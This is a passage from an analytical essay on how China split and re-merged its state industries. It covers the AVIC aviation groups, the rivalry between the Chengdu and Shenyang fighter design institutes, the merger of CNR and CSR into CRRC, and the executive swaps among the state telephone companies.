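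The new fighters are no better evidence, because work on them began before the split. Chengdu was already developing the J-10 and a lighter export fighter, the FC-1. In 1996 China signed a licence to build the Su-27, and the first one from the Shenyang plant flew in 1998. According to Cheung, China built nearly 100 of them by 2005, then copied the design without permission and broke off talks about building more, which infuriated Moscow. Both the J-10 and the Shenyang copy still depended on Russian engines in 2010. On the civil side, *Ready for Takeoff*, a RAND study by Cliff, Ohlandt and Yang, credits the industry's progress partly to government support and partly to its work for foreign aircraft makers.

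Staff numbers are a better measure of what managers did. AVIC I cut its workforce by about 15% between 1999 and 2008, to 240,000. AVIC II told FlightGlobal early on that it would cut 50,000 of its 210,000 workers within five years, but it still had more than 200,000 in 2008. Despite what AVIC II's Cui De Gang had hoped, AVIC I's cuts apparently put little pressure on his group, perhaps because the state did not want to add to unemployment and had to approve large layoffs.

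The effect of the split is hard to isolate because Beijing divided all five big defence corporations in the same month. The aircraft industry therefore cannot be compared with a big defence corporation that had the same extra money, new procurement system and sort of Russian help but stayed whole. Comparing the industry before and after 1999 mixes the effect of the split with that of everything else that changed, and comparing AVIC I with AVIC II does not help because the split created both.

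The re-merger offers a second, weak test. If the division had been driving profits, they might have faltered once it ended. But AVIC's profits rose by 14% in 2009, its first full year as a single company, according to a Xinhua report that Cheung cites. The economy also received heavy stimulus that year, so the split may still have had some effect. But profits could grow under either arrangement, which suggests that the number of groups didn't have a large effect.

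### The case for putting them back together

In February 2007 the State Council approved in principle the development of a large aircraft, meaning an airliner with more than 150 seats or a freighter weighing over 100 tonnes at take-off. By the end of the year there were rumours of a merger. Xinhua's *Aviation makers likely consolidate for large jets* (2008) relayed a newspaper report that the aim was to concentrate the two groups' resources and prepare the industry to build large jets. An AVIC I executive said COSTIND and other government bodies were drafting the plan, according to domain-b's *AVIC Group set for restructuring* (2008). Later in 2008 the government put AVIC I's general manager in charge of preparing the merged company.

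Building a large airliner was a strong reason to pool the two groups' money and engineers, but it only weakly supported merging them entirely. According to FlightGlobal, state media had mentioned a narrower option in January 2008, in which only the groups' civil manufacturing businesses would be combined. Beijing gave the airliner to a separate company in May, six months before the new AVIC was formed.

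Size was another reason for the merger. Cheung says the two groups were too small to compete with Boeing, Lockheed Martin or EADS, the European parent of Airbus. Adding AVIC II would not have helped much with this. According to FlightGlobal, AVIC I had assets of more than 100 billion yuan in 2008 and AVIC II had 31.5 billion, so the merger made AVIC I less than a third larger, and much of AVIC II's business was making cars.

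Planners also wanted to reduce duplication and combine scattered resources. *China Repackages Aerospace Industry* (Perrett, 2008) describes a "fuzzy structure" in which each group loosely managed plants that seldom worked closely together. A merger could plausibly help with this, most obviously in engines, for which the two groups depended on each other.

But much of the duplication dated from the Third Line, and a new head office could not remove it by decree. Two years after the merger, Cheung still counted more than 130 large and medium-sized factories and institutes across the country, often with the same capabilities. He blamed local protectionism, distance and "intense rivalry" for the lack of co-operation among them.

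### COMAC and the new AVIC

The Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, or COMAC, was founded in Shanghai on 11 May 2008 to build the large airliner. Seven shareholders, listed in the Jamestown Foundation's *Fusing Chinese Commercial and Military Aviation Industries*, provided its 19 billion yuan of capital.

| Shareholder | Contribution (billion yuan) | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 6 | 32% |
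| Shanghai city government | 5 | 26% |
| AVIC I | 4 | 21% |
| AVIC II | 1 | 5% |
| Baosteel, Chinalco and Sinochem (state firms) | 1 each | 5% each |

Most of AVIC I's contribution was probably its commercial aircraft subsidiary, which was developing the ARJ21. AVIC II's Harbin venture passed to the merged AVIC, while the ARJ21 went to COMAC, in which AVIC now held about a quarter of the capital. AVIC therefore had a stake in both of the competing regional jet programmes. It had good reason to want COMAC to succeed and less reason to lobby hard for an E190 line in Harbin, so its support for the Harbin venture was half-hearted at best. It is impossible to know whether this affected the government's silence towards Embraer.

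The merged AVIC began work in November 2008. Its planners also reorganized its factories by product, which may have mattered more than the merger. Perrett described six main businesses.

| Business | Main assets |
|---|---|
| Transport Aircraft | Civil factories in Xi'an, Chengdu and Shenyang |
| Defense Division | Combat aircraft factories in Chengdu and Shenyang, plus military work from Xi'an and Hongdu |
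| Avicopter | Helicopter factories, including those at Harbin and Changhe |
| Aviation Engine Industry | Engine factories and research centres |
| General Aviation | Facilities in Guizhou and Shijiazhuang |
| Aviation Systems | About 40 equipment factories and institutes |

This meant breaking up some old local companies in Xi'an, Chengdu and Shenyang, where AVIC separated the civil workshops from the military ones and gave them to different managers. AVIC limited Transport Aircraft to the role of supplier on the ARJ21 and the large airliner so that the business could seek work from Boeing and Airbus as well as COMAC. A senior AVIC executive told Perrett that the tools for becoming competitive were "specialization and commercialization". Others expected AVIC to let the six businesses go one by one as they became more efficient.

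The merged company did not divide work entirely by product line, because existing programmes stayed where they were. Harbin, for instance, kept its small fixed-wing aircraft when it joined the helicopter business. Hongdu's military work went to the Defense Division and Guizhou's facilities to General Aviation, so their rival trainers were still managed separately. By 2009 AVIC also planned to expand into clean energy and information technology and to raise its revenue fivefold, to 1 trillion yuan, by 2017. The headline of Perrett's *Avic Advances But Struggles To Maintain Focus* suggests that by 2014 the company was making progress but having trouble staying focused.

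### Who was right about the split?

Yuen Liben, an adviser to AVIC I, welcomed the merger. "From the very beginning the two firms should not have been split up," he told the South China Morning Post (*Avic firms reuniting to form aircraft manufacturing giant*). Beijing had hoped that competition would improve Chinese technology, he said, but dispersing the industry's resources had only weakened both companies.

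An adviser to AVIC I could be expected to support the merger, since AVIC I was about to absorb the smaller AVIC II. His argument is also weak on technology, because AVIC I had held nearly all the research institutes throughout the split, and reuniting them with AVIC II's three could not have transformed Chinese aircraft design. He is more persuasive about factories and suppliers, which the government had divided more evenly.

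A foreign industry executive quoted anonymously by the Jamestown Foundation also saw no significant economic benefit from the split, but for a different reason. Beijing had opened the industry to domestic competition while keeping foreigners out, and the executive thought the trouble this caused outweighed the benefit. The regional jet case partly supports this view, because Chinese airlines preferred a foreign aircraft but the government would not let its manufacturer compete on equal terms.

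Chinese aircraft makers still faced some foreign competition, however. Airlines could buy E190s from Brazil, and Chinese fighter plants had competed with Russian ones since the early 1990s. If a Chinese fighter was late or disappointing, the air force could order the Su-30 from Russia instead. Chinese companies also learned a great deal from their Russian competitors through the Su-27 licence, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress in fighters came from competing with Russia and how much from copying it.

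Cheung gives more credit to the reforms of the late 1990s as a whole than to the split, which was only one of them. The air force gained the leading role in setting requirements and overseeing development. Research money moved from failing projects to promising ones, and a new generation of managers cut costs and laid off tens of thousands of workers. Cheung does not try to measure the effect of each reform separately, and he testified in 2010, when the industry was near the top of a long boom. But his account can explain why aircraft improved even when AVIC II offered no alternative to them, which the split cannot. AVIC I's fighter plants had no competitor in the other group, but the air force, their customer, had more money and more influence over their work.

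The Lowy Institute commentary is the harshest. It describes both groups as continuing to "stumble" after 1999, calls the reunited AVIC "ungainly and inefficient", and approves only of moving airliners to COMAC. It gives no figures, and its description of two companies stumbling until 2008 seems inconsistent with five years of record profits. But those profits depended heavily on state spending, so they do not show that either group had become efficient.

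Cheung's account is the most convincing of these. Few customers gained a choice through the split or lost one through the merger, so neither is likely to have made much difference to the aircraft that China built. Changes in who controlled the money probably mattered more.

### Engines leave AVIC

The government kept military aircraft in one company, AVIC, but removed its engine business in August 2016 to form the Aero Engine Corporation of China, with 50 billion yuan of registered capital. Cheung had earlier called engines one of the industry's biggest weaknesses. AVIC and COMAC became minority shareholders in the new company, alongside the central government and the city of Beijing.

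The new company put nearly all of the country's aircraft engine makers under an owner whose only business was engines. Within AVIC, engine designers had competed for money and attention with aircraft builders, who could often import an engine when the Chinese one was late. The separation gave engine makers their own budget and leadership. It was more a change in priorities than an attempt at competition, because it did not give customers a second Chinese supplier.

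AVIC, COMAC and the engine company were still separate central firms on the official list of July 2025. AVIC builds the fighters, military transports, helicopters and trainers. COMAC builds the ARJ21, which it now calls the C909, and the larger C919, which began flying passengers in 2023. GE Aerospace notes that the C919 uses engines from CFM International, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran. China's most prominent civil aircraft therefore still depends on foreign suppliers and on the governments that license their exports.

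Each of the three has little competition within China in its own field. Airlines can still make COMAC compete with Boeing and Airbus, at least where the government lets them choose. The air force can order fighters from only one Chinese company, AVIC, so any domestic alternative has to come from another AVIC design team.

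## Chengdu against Shenyang: fighter design within one group

Two of AVIC's design institutes have produced modern fighters, one in Shenyang in the north-east and the other in Chengdu in the south-west. Each is a state research organisation paired with a nearby factory. They have competed since the early 1980s under a shared parent, which was a government ministry until 1993, then AVIC, then AVIC I, then AVIC again.

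### A second fighter team

Chengdu's institute began as part of Shenyang's. In May 1970, according to interviews that Huanqiu published in 2025, a special train took more than 300 people from Shenyang to Chengdu to continue work on a fighter called the J-9. The move was part of the Third Line policy of moving defence work inland. So little was ready for the newcomers that they built some of their own housing and grew rice and sweet potatoes.

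The J-9 never flew, but while working on it the Chengdu engineers tried an unusual layout with canards, small wings set ahead of the main wing. They tested it nearly 10,000 times in wind tunnels, according to a People's Daily article carried by Huanqiu. After the programme ended, Song Wencong, who ran the institute's general design office, told a small group to prepare several new fighter designs every year in case the institute needed one.

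The policy that left the industry with too many factories also gave China its second fighter design team. A planner looking for waste in the 1970s could reasonably have closed the Chengdu institute.

### The J-10 contest

In 1981 the air force's commander, Zhang Tingfa, proposed a new fighter to Deng Xiaoping and estimated that it would need 500 million yuan, a tenth of the military's official equipment spending for 1990. Deng ordered the project late that year, after discussion in the Central Military Commission, and the aviation ministry and a forerunner of COSTIND organised the work. Three institutes proposed designs, according to *Research, Development, and Acquisition in China's Aviation Industry* (Erickson, Lu and colleagues, 2014).

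| Designer | Layout | Similar foreign aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Shenyang | Strakes, narrow extensions running forward from the wing along the body; based on its J-13 project | American F-16 |
| Hongdu, in Nanchang | Variable sweep, with wings that swing back for high speed | Soviet MiG-23 and Su-24 |
| Chengdu | Canards; based on the J-9 | Swedish Viggen |

Chengdu nearly missed the contest, by its own account. Song was in Guizhou working on another aircraft when a caller invited his institute to a meeting in Beijing in February 1982. The caller said the design was "basically decided" and Chengdu should send a few people to help polish it. When they arrived, officials asked whether they had their own proposal and gave Song 15 minutes to present it. His colleagues borrowed transparencies from another institute and spent the night copying drawings and performance curves onto them.

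Xinmin Weekly's *歼10为何一鸣惊人* (2025) gives a similar account, in which only Shenyang and Nanchang were bidding and Song had come as a reviewer. He argued that China should stop designing fighters mainly to fly high and fast in defence of its own territory. He wanted the new fighter to be agile, to fight well at close range and with medium-range missiles, and to attack targets on land and at sea. Navy and air force delegates backed him strongly, and the ministry sent the institutes home to improve their designs for a second round.

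Song presented again two months later, comparing the strengths and weaknesses of several layouts. The discussions lasted until February 1984, when a meeting in Hebei province settled on Chengdu's canard design. In 1986 the Central Military Commission and the State Council jointly approved the programme, and Song became chief designer at the age of 56.

Much of this detail comes from Chengdu veterans, and the Chinese articles appeared in the months after Pakistan flew export J-10s in combat against India in May 2025, when the aircraft was a source of national pride. The story of an underdog with 15 minutes and borrowed transparencies may therefore be embellished. Erickson and colleagues, writing 11 years earlier, count Chengdu as one of the three bidders from the start. But they also report Chengdu's claim that the state had first assigned the aircraft to Shenyang, and they agree that Shenyang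 was confident of winning.

### Two explanations for the result

Chengdu attributes its victory to an unconventional design that promised better performance than Shenyang's conservative one. Shenyang blames its loss on the J-8, an earlier fighter whose frequent technical problems had damaged its reputation.

The J-8 shook violently during flight tests after its first flight in 1969. According to a 2022 profile in AVIC's newspaper, Gu Songfen, a Shenyang designer with no flight training, went up three times in a trainer aircraft to photograph the airflow around the J-8's rear fuselage before his team stopped the shaking.

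Both explanations may be right. Officials who remembered the J-8 had reason to doubt Shenyang's promises, and Chengdu gave them an alternative. But they can't have been looking for a low-risk choice, since more than 60% of the technology in Chengdu's design was new, and a canard fighter needed fly-by-wire controls, with which China had no experience. Xinmin Weekly gives this inexperience as one reason Chengdu did not enter a bid at first.

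The officials also chose between designs on paper, without the competing prototypes that Nelson recommended. This saved money, but they learned little about which aircraft would work. Competition may explain why China picked Chengdu's design, but it is only part of the reason the design succeeded, because Chengdu then needed help from abroad. Its engineers joined a delegation to the French manufacturer Dassault, which taught them its approach to fly-by-wire and supplied design software. The J-10 also resembles Israel's Lavi fighter closely enough to have raised suspicions of Israeli involvement.

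Erickson and colleagues judge this to be the first use of competition in Chinese military aircraft design. Until then, the state had assigned each aircraft to an institute. If Chengdu's account is accurate, officials meant to do the same in 1982 and changed their minds after hearing Song. Either way, the contest began 16 years before the military set up the General Armament Department and 17 years before the government divided AVIC. It required only a second team with a design ready and a customer willing to listen, not a separate company or a modern procurement agency.

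The pressure on Chengdu eased once it had won, because Shenyang was not building a rival aircraft to the same requirement. The J-10 first flew in March 1998, 14 years after its design was chosen, and the air force declared it operational in April 2004. Some of the delay was due to a lack of money. According to Erickson and colleagues, China's leaders lost interest in the project in the late 1980s and funded it properly again only after seeing how American weapons performed in the 1991 Gulf War. The Chengdu factory had to raise 80 million yuan itself.

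### Shenyang's other work

Shenyang still had plenty of work after losing the J-10 to Chengdu. In 1980 it had begun the J-8II, a heavily modified version of its troubled J-8. The J-8II first flew in 1984 and became a core aircraft of both the air force and the navy, so the air force had a newer Shenyang fighter to fly while it waited for Chengdu's. Shenyang also built the Su-27 and a copy of it, the J-11B. Its later J-16 and carrier-based J-15 belong to the same Russian family.

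This kept Shenyang's institute and factory busy, but engineers learn less from adapting a Russian airframe than from designing a new one. Chengdu was gaining that design experience on the J-10. Yang Wei, whom the Chengdu institute sent to Dassault five months after he graduated, later became chief designer of its next fighter, the J-20. Winning one contest left Chengdu better prepared for another, so the gap between the two institutes could easily have widened until Shenyang could no longer compete.

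### The J-20 and the J-35

The J-20, a large stealth fighter that has canards like the J-10, first flew on 11 January 2011. Chengdu had begun preliminary research on it before the J-10 flew. Erickson and colleagues report that many Chinese publications discuss competition between Chengdu and Shenyang over this aircraft too, but there is much less public evidence than for the J-10. Outside observers usually date the air force's choice to about 2008. There are no memoirs of evaluation meetings to explain the choice, and observers' explanations for Chengdu's second victory are mostly guesses.

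Outsiders have a mixed record of predicting Chinese fighter development. In May 2010 Cheung thought China would probably be unable to produce an equivalent of the American F-22 within ten years, and that its next fighter would more likely resemble the less stealthy French Rafale. The J-20 first flew eight months later and entered service in 2017.

Shenyang had its own stealth fighter, the FC-31, in the air by October 2012. It was smaller than the J-20 and at first often called the J-31. Raska and Krolikowski (2013), in *China's Military Aviation Industry*, listed it with the J-20 as one of two new stealth prototypes. Most outside accounts say that Shenyang and AVIC began the FC-31 without a Chinese military order and hoped to export it.

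The navy appears to have rescued Shenyang's design. A carrier version, the J-35, flew in 2021, and a land-based version for the air force, the J-35A, made its public debut at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. The J-20 had first appeared in public at the same show eight years earlier (Newdick 2026, *China’s Naval Developments Set For The Spotlight At Zhuhai Airshow*).

China Military Online's *PLA Air Force Aircraft for Airshow China 2026 all arrive in Zhuhai* (2026) lists the J-35A, J-20A and J-16 among the aircraft the air force brought to the next show, so the air force now has stealth fighters from both institutes. The J-35A on static display carries AVIC's badge on its tail fins instead of the air force's. Observers quoted in Sun's *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display* (2026) thought AVIC might be presenting it as a possible export.

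It isn't clear whether the armed forces bought the J-35 because they needed it or because Shenyang needed the work. The navy had good reasons to buy it, since Shenyang already built its carrier fighter and the J-20 is large for a carrier's deck. The air force's reasons are harder to see from outside, but it may have wanted a smaller and cheaper companion to the J-20, or more stealth fighters than Chengdu could build.

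### Two aircraft without tails

In late December 2024, pictures of two unfamiliar Chinese combat aircraft without tail fins appeared online. Observers attribute the larger one, which has three engines, to Chengdu and call it the J-36. They attribute the smaller, twin-engined one to Shenyang and call it the J-50 or J-XDS. These names are unofficial. As of August 2026, China had not confirmed the J-36's name, although versions of the aircraft were flying regularly in public view (Łysoń 2026, *Chiny szlifują myśliwiec szóstej generacji na oczach całego świata*).

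The photographs are good evidence that both aircraft exist and that Chengdu is still changing its design. In July, Российская газета's *Доработан китайский самолет шестого поколения J-36* (2026) reported on pictures of what was presumably a fifth prototype, with altered air intakes and engine nozzles, but found no confirmation of rumours that small-scale production had begun. In September, Trevithick's *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (2026) described further refinements visible in video footage. The second aircraft was also still flying, and Satam's *New Image of China’s J-XDS Stealth Jet Reveal Interesting Features* (2026) discussed new unofficial pictures of it with a painted nose cone.

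Outsiders cannot tell from photographs whether the two aircraft are competing. If the air force has asked both institutes to meet the same requirement, it is funding a contest between flying prototypes, which it did not do in the 1980s. But the difference in size suggests that the aircraft may have different roles, with the smaller one perhaps intended partly for the navy. If the air force orders one and cancels the other, that would suggest they were competing. Orders for both would be weak evidence either way, because the air force has bought competing designs before, such as the JL-9 and L-15 trainers.

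### Why the rivalry lasted

Chengdu and Shenyang have been rivals for over 40 years, while AVIC I and AVIC II struggled to find anything to compete over. The two pairs differ largely because both institutes design fighters for the Chinese armed forces, which know what they want from a fighter and have to fly the ones they choose. In 1982 the military had no say over the ministry's factories and no General Armament Department to bargain for it, but its delegates' enthusiasm kept open a contest that the ministry had thought was nearly over.

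The designs were also comparable, roughly as Maskin and colleagues' condition requires. Two fighters proposed for the same requirement face the same likely enemies and depend on many of the same suppliers, so a difference in performance is probably due at least partly to the designers.

Both losing firms survived. Shenyang kept its institute and factory, and most of its later work was on fighters. Hongdu mainly made trainers and attack aircraft. By 2013 Raska and Krolikowski listed only trainers among Hongdu's main products, and the later fighter contests that observers describe have been between Chengdu and Shenyang. Keeping a losing organisation open is evidently not enough to keep it competing. Its engineers also need work in the same field, or after twenty years their expertise will be in something else.

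Changes at the top of the industry made little difference to this. The Defense Division that AVIC set up after the re-merger could have been a step towards combining the Chengdu and Shenyang factories, but AVIC had broken it up by 2023. *Organization and Structure of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)* (Long, Corbett and Shats, 2024) shows the two design institutes and the two factories as four separate units reporting directly to AVIC. After owning both fighter makers for 15 years, AVIC was managing them less closely together than at the start.

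### What two teams cost

According to Cheung, the poor co-operation that he blamed partly on rivalry kept the aircraft industry from reaching economies of scale or bringing related research together in one place, and it hampered consolidation. He was describing the whole industry, so Chengdu and Shenyang are responsible for only some of this. But two fighter makers do need two sets of designers and two assembly lines. The air force also has to stock parts and train mechanics for more types of aircraft than it would if one institute designed them all. Despite the expense, having a second airframe team gave China no protection in 2010 against an embargo on the Russian engines that both institutes' fighters needed.

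Rivals also have reason to keep useful discoveries to themselves. If Shenyang's engineers learn how to stop a new wing from shaking, they lose an advantage by telling Chengdu. A common parent can help by ordering both to share. Experts from various institutes attended the J-10 evaluation meetings, and the programme later set up more than 160 research projects involving factories and institutes across the country. But engineers who review a competitor's design can borrow its best ideas or exaggerate its faults.

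### Should the loser be spared?

In Lazear and Rosen's terms, giving the loser other work narrows the gap between the prizes. Suppose a fighter contract is worth 100 billion yuan to the winning institute and the state gives the loser other work worth 60 billion. Each institute then has 40 billion at stake. If the loser got nothing, each would have 100 billion at stake and would presumably work harder.

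But an institute that gets nothing will probably close, and the survivor will win the next contract whatever it proposes. The state would get one fierce contest and then have no competition. Creating a new competitor would be slow. After the train journey, Chengdu's team took 14 years to produce its winning design, even though it started with experienced people from Shenyang, and another 14 to fly it.

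The example also leaves out prestige, which may matter a lot to engineers who could spend half a career on one aircraft. Shenyang's behaviour suggests that losing still mattered there. If outside accounts of the FC-31 are right, the institute had lost two major contests and had years of Su-27 work ahead of it, yet it developed a stealth fighter that no Chinese customer had ordered. A less flattering explanation is that a state company could take the risk because someone else would cover the loss, as Kornai would have expected. Even so, the armed forces now fly the resulting aircraft.

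Sparing Shenyang has probably done more to preserve the rivalry than to weaken it. Fighter contests are rare, and the ability to enter one takes so long to build that threatening to close the loser would be a wasteful way to motivate people. The policy's weakness is that it puts little pressure on either firm between contests, when the winner has its contract and the loser has other orders. The air force waited two decades for the J-10, and for most of that time a budget cut was a greater threat to Chengdu than Shenyang was.

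## Other state industries that were split, and which of them were rejoined

In July 1999 the government divided five defence corporations, including AVIC, and it has since merged or agreed to merge four of the five pairs. The exception is the space and missile industry, which still has two groups and no announced merger. AVIC's reunion in 2008 was therefore typical, though it happened roughly a decade before the next merger.

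### The defence pairs

| Industry | Groups from 1999 | Re-merger | Main stated reason | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | AVIC I and AVIC II | 2008 | Pool resources and reduce duplication | One group, AVIC |
| Nuclear | China National Nuclear; China Nuclear Engineering and Construction | 2018 | Join construction to the rest of the industry | One group |
| Shipbuilding | China State Shipbuilding; China Shipbuilding Industry | 2019 | Build a world-class shipbuilder | One group |
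| Ordnance | China North (Norinco Group); China South | Approved in June 2025 | None in the companies' notices | Transfer apparently unfinished in April |
| Space and missiles | China Aerospace Science and Technology (CASC); China Aerospace Science and Industry (CASIC) | None | – | Two groups |

The nuclear groups had the least to compete over. China National Nuclear made fuel and ran reactors, while the other group built power stations, so the merger joined a customer to one of its contractors. The shipbuilders overlapped far more. Both sold merchant ships abroad, and their yards in Shanghai and Dalian built destroyers of the same class, which gave the navy a good chance to compare costs and delivery times. Both yards stayed open after 2019, so the navy may still be able to compare them. The groups' main listed shipbuilding companies did not combine until 2025.

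The split seems to have had little to do with how well each industry did afterwards. In their 2009 review, Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper found the greatest progress in shipbuilding and defence electronics, while aviation and ordnance lagged. Missile and space companies had been a "pocket of excellence" all along. They thought the best explanation was that civilian business gave some industries access to foreign technology and production methods. Chinese yards were building ships for the world market, and makers of guns and tanks had no equivalent business. Shipbuilding, aviation and ordnance had all been split, so the split can't explain on its own why their results differed. It may still have helped shipbuilding more, because the two shipbuilding groups had more business to compete for.

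The ordnance merger was also a split. China South made weapons, but most of its business was cars, including the Changan brand. Caixin Global (2025) reported that SASAC planned to give the weapons business to Norinco Group and combine the cars with Dongfeng, another central carmaker. SASAC then dropped the car merger. According to China South's notice to bondholders (2025), the State Council approved a different plan, under which the car business would become a separate central enterprise and Norinco Group would receive the rest. The part joining Norinco Group, which is everything outside the car business, brought in 43.8 billion of China South's 327.2 billion yuan in revenue in 2024, or about 13%.

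Changan became China's third centrally owned carmaker in July 2025, as Huang reported in *China's Changan Auto Is Restructured as a State-Owned Enterprise* (2025). Beijing made it the 100th company on the list of central enterprises as a step towards reducing their number later.

The merger of the weapons half has moved slowly. In June 2025 Great Wall Military Industry, a listed subsidiary of China South, warned investors that legal procedures remained and the outcome was uncertain. Ten months later another subsidiary, 建设工业, which makes firearms and car parts, still listed China South as its ultimate controller in its annual report (*2025 年年度报告全文*, 2026). By contrast, Sinopec, the oil company, absorbed the state's jet-fuel supplier in little more than six months. The Party leadership and State Council approved that merger at the end of 2025, the last regulatory clearance came on 18 June 2026,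 and the new company registration followed on 9 July (Securities Daily, 2026).

CASC and CASIC were still operating separately in 2026. CASC is the main builder of space rockets, and CASIC concentrates on missiles, though it also makes small launchers. In March the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) carried a report, *Reusable Rocket Models Being Developed*, that CASC was developing two reusable rockets with different recovery methods. In June a share-sale notice on the business website Taibo (2026) described two Nanjing companies as CASIC subsidiaries. The parents are very unlikely to have merged earlier in the year, since Securities Daily called Sinopec's merger the first of 2026 between whole central groups.

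### Two train makers abroad

The clearest case of Beijing merging two companies because they competed too hard is that of its two state train makers. In 2000 the government removed the state train maker from the railway ministry and split it in two, according to Thailand Construction's *China rail firms eye global market with merger*. The two companies became known as CNR and CSR, for north and south. At home they sold mainly to the national railway operator, and abroad they often competed for the same orders.

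Asian Legal Business describes two of these contests. In 2011 CNR and CSR fought a price war over a Turkish contract, which a South Korean company won. In 2013 they quarrelled over trains for Argentina, and the railway ministry publicly criticised them.

According to *China CNR Accused Domestic Archrival CSR of Low-Price Competition in Argentina*, an account on a trade website, the official chamber of commerce for machinery exporters expected Chinese companies to clear their prices with it before bidding. But CSR allegedly approached the Argentine authorities privately and quoted much less than the others. The chamber called the companies to a meeting in Beijing that February. CNR complained that CSR's prices would hurt Chinese train makers in other countries too. CITIC Construction, a state contractor that had spent about a decade in Argentina, said CSR was wrecking the price level it had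 built up there. The Argentines no longer trusted Chinese quotations, according to the same account. CSR won two Argentine orders in 2013 worth about $1 billion in total, according to AJOT, a trade journal.

These accusations came from competitors with good reason to dislike low prices, and CSR may have been able to build the trains more cheaply. But the state owned both companies, so it had its own reason to object to low bids. Suppose a foreign railway will pay up to $120 million for trains that either company can build for $80 million. A lone Chinese bidder could ask for almost $120 million. Two might push each other down to $85 million, leaving the Chinese state about $35 million worse off whichever won.

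But if a South Korean company offers $90 million, a merged Chinese company would have to bid less than that to win, so the merger would bring in less than $5 million extra. CNR and CSR described foreign tenders in roughly these terms when they asked Singapore to clear their merger. According to *Proposed Merger between China CNR Corporation Limited and CSR Corporation Limited*, a summary by Singapore's competition regulator, CCS, they called bidding for metro trains "very intense and dynamic" and saw no insurmountable barriers to new suppliers. Companies would be expected to tell a regulator this, but the result in Turkey suggests their claim had some merit.

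### The making of CRRC

By late 2014 CNR and CSR were in merger talks. Premier Li Keqiang had been promoting Chinese high-speed trains on his foreign trips for a year, and Beijing Review (2014), a state magazine, reported that the merger was meant to end the infighting, reduce waste and give China more bargaining power. Li Jin, an expert it quoted, pointed out that when state companies merge, a strong one usually takes over a failing one, whereas CNR and CSR were "neck and neck". The magazine complained that the two companies' businesses overlapped, but it also quoted someone who thought they would complement each other because CNR was good at locomotives and CSR at multiple-unit trains.

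CNR and CSR announced the merger on 30 December 2014. The Lowy Institute calls it a "shotgun wedding", reportedly ordered by a frustrated cabinet and unpopular with managers who were notorious for disliking each other. The companies said the merger would help them use resources more efficiently and compete with Bombardier and Siemens. Size was a weak argument for merging, since Railway Technology put their combined annual revenue at about $33 billion, against $18 billion for Bombardier, which also made aircraft. Siemens had revenue of $96.5 billion, but trains were a small part of that.

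The merged company, CRRC, began work on 1 June 2015 with 175,700 employees, according to PYMNTS. The merger was meant to stop CNR and CSR undercutting each other abroad. The two had together held more than 90% of the Chinese market, so it also left the national railway with no real alternative supplier. At that point no Chinese company had won a foreign contract for a bullet train.

The economist Brian Viard used share prices to test whether investors expected CRRC to become more efficient or just to charge more. He first looked at competing train makers, but they were diversified manufacturers whose shares might not react much to news about trains, and the test was inconclusive. He then looked at shares in CRRC's customer, the railway, which should fall if the merger was going to raise train prices and rise if it was going to cut costs. On 4 September 2014, when the merger news came out,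 the railway shares he used rose 1.2% while the Hong Kong market fell.

That would be mild evidence for efficiency if the shares were those of China Railway Corporation, the national operator, as Viard thought. But the corporation was not listed, so the shares must have been another railway company's, and his test provides little evidence about the main buyer of Chinese trains. Even with the right shares, one day's trading would show only what investors expected, not what CRRC later charged.

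CRRC's experience abroad better shows whether the merger achieved its aim. The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, reports that customers wanted local jobs, so CRRC opened factories in countries including the United States, Australia, India and Turkey, which raised its costs. Setbacks on foreign projects also became a considerable burden. Ending competition between CNR and CSR addressed neither problem. CRRC's size also gave Siemens and Alstom an argument for combining their train businesses, but the European Commission blocked that merger in 2019.

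### One personnel office for three telephone companies

China's telephone companies sell mostly to people in China, and the government has kept them competing. In 1994 it set up China Unicom to challenge the telecommunications ministry's monopoly. It later split off China Telecom's mobile business to form China Mobile, and in 2002 it gave China Telecom's northern network to China Netcom.

One evening in 2004, the Party's Central Organisation Department swapped the heads of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, all of which were listed on stock exchanges. The National later recalled the swap and compared it to AT&T, Verizon and Comcast exchanging chief executives. Hedgeweek also listed the 2004 moves, and the South China Morning Post reported another swap in 2015 that involved two of the same men.

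| Executive | Move in 2004 | Move in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Jianzhou | China Unicom to China Mobile | – |
| Wang Xiaochu | China Mobile to China Telecom | China Telecom to China Unicom |
| Chang Xiaobing | China Telecom to China Unicom | China Unicom to China Telecom |

Chang thus returned to the company he had left 11 years earlier, and Wang Xiaochu had by then held senior posts at all three companies. In 2019 China Telecom's next chairman, Yang Jie, left to run China Mobile, according to Caixin Global's *China Telecom Chairman Resigns to Take Reins at China Mobile* (2019).

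Goldman Sachs told clients in 2004 that the government wanted "to curb irrational industry competition" and protect profits (quoted in Guo and Chen, 2004, *China Mobile to have new manager*). The bank also saw the exchange as a sign of coming mergers, perhaps in the first half of 2005. The mergers happened three years later than that.

The swaps could restrain competition without the Party having to forbid a price cut or even mention it. Suppose the head of China Unicom is considering a price cut that would earn his company 2 billion yuan and cost China Mobile 5 billion. He has good reason to go ahead if he expects to stay at Unicom, but if he may be running China Mobile next year, he would inherit the damage. The officials who decide his next job can also see both companies' accounts.

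Goldman Sachs was guessing at the motive, though. Hedgeweek's commentary called the exchange "musical chairs" but also standard practice in the Chinese bureaucracy, and predicted little immediate effect on the companies. The Party also rotates provincial leaders, and stopping price wars can't be the reason for that. The swaps didn't end the rivalry either. In 2015 a Bernstein analyst thought the exchange was good for Unicom and bad for China Telecom, which would make little sense if the companies had stopped competing or if it didn't matter who ran them. The fear of inheriting a rival's problems probably discouraged the most destructive price cuts but left plenty of ordinary competition.

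### Fewer companies, more mobile networks

In May 2008 SASAC announced a plan to turn five telephone companies into three. China Mobile took over Tietong, a small fixed-line company. China Unicom merged with Netcom. Unicom kept one of its two mobile networks, and China Telecom got the other. Economic Observer (2008) noted that SASAC had drawn up the list of top appointments before the reorganization began. The former head of Netcom became Party secretary of China Mobile, and a former president of Unicom took the same post at China Telecom.

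The plan reduced the number of companies but raised the number with a full mobile network from two to three. Shares in China Mobile's listed subsidiary fell 3.8% on the day of the announcement, although the plan did not directly involve it, presumably because investors expected tougher competition. Shu Huaying, a professor of telecommunications in Beijing, was disappointed because he thought the government had merely reshuffled existing resources and left China Mobile much stronger than the others. But China Mobile was handicapped by its large investment in a Chinese standard for third-generation phones that looked unpromising at the time.

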